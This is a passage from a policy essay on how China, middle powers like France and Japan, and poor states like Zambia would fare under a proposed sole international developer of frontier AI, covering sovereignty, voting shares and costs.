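The terms would have to be very different from those in MacAskill's draft, which would give China little influence even if it bought every share on sale. In return, China would give up an independent programme and depend on a body led by its main rival, and both the security and the equality objections would be justified. Having only one supplier of frontier AI would also conflict with China's stated principles. Fu told the Security Council that every country has the right to choose AI technologies, products and services according to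 its own needs.

#### A middle power

The reply to the sovereignty objection is much stronger for a country like France or Japan. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and that the computers for it will cost more than $20 billion. A developer also has to keep spending to stay at the frontier. A middle power would therefore give up a right to develop frontier AI that it probably could not afford to use alone.

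A country might be able to exercise that right jointly with others. In September, President Emmanuel Macron asked the General Assembly to support a "coalition of the independents" that would pool computing power and build a shared open-source frontier model, so that its members would not have to become "vassals" of either superpower. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, instead announced an AI defence partnership with the United States.

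A middle power that could reach the frontier through Macron's coalition would keep more independence there than by joining a sole developer, because it could share control without accepting a ban. If the coalition fell far behind, a sole developer would be more attractive, provided the country had enough votes to influence its decisions. In MacAskill's draft, the other eight founders would average about 2% of the votes each. France would not be a founder and would have to buy its votes.

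#### A poor state

A country like Togo or Zambia would give up almost nothing it could use, since it will not be training frontier AI. The sovereignty objections are weakest for such countries, but so is the promise of a greater say. Under MacAskill's draft, their shares of the equity would be tiny and might carry no votes. Participating effectively also costs money. Zambia abstained on the Russian resolution because nobody had secured the funds for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the next UN dialogue on AI.

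Poor countries currently benefit a little from competition between the superpowers. Ethiopia and Cameroon are founding members of China's new organisation, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), and Xi has promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. Divided equally among the more than 130 members of the Group of 77, that would be fewer than 40 places each. The United States offers loans for buying American AI and volunteers to help install it. A sole developer would have no rival to outbid, so even these modest offers might end.

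Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres said "every nation needs a seat at the table" at the founding of the Chinese organisation. A guaranteed right to use the models, along with their own chips to run them on, would probably be worth more to the poorest countries than a seat.
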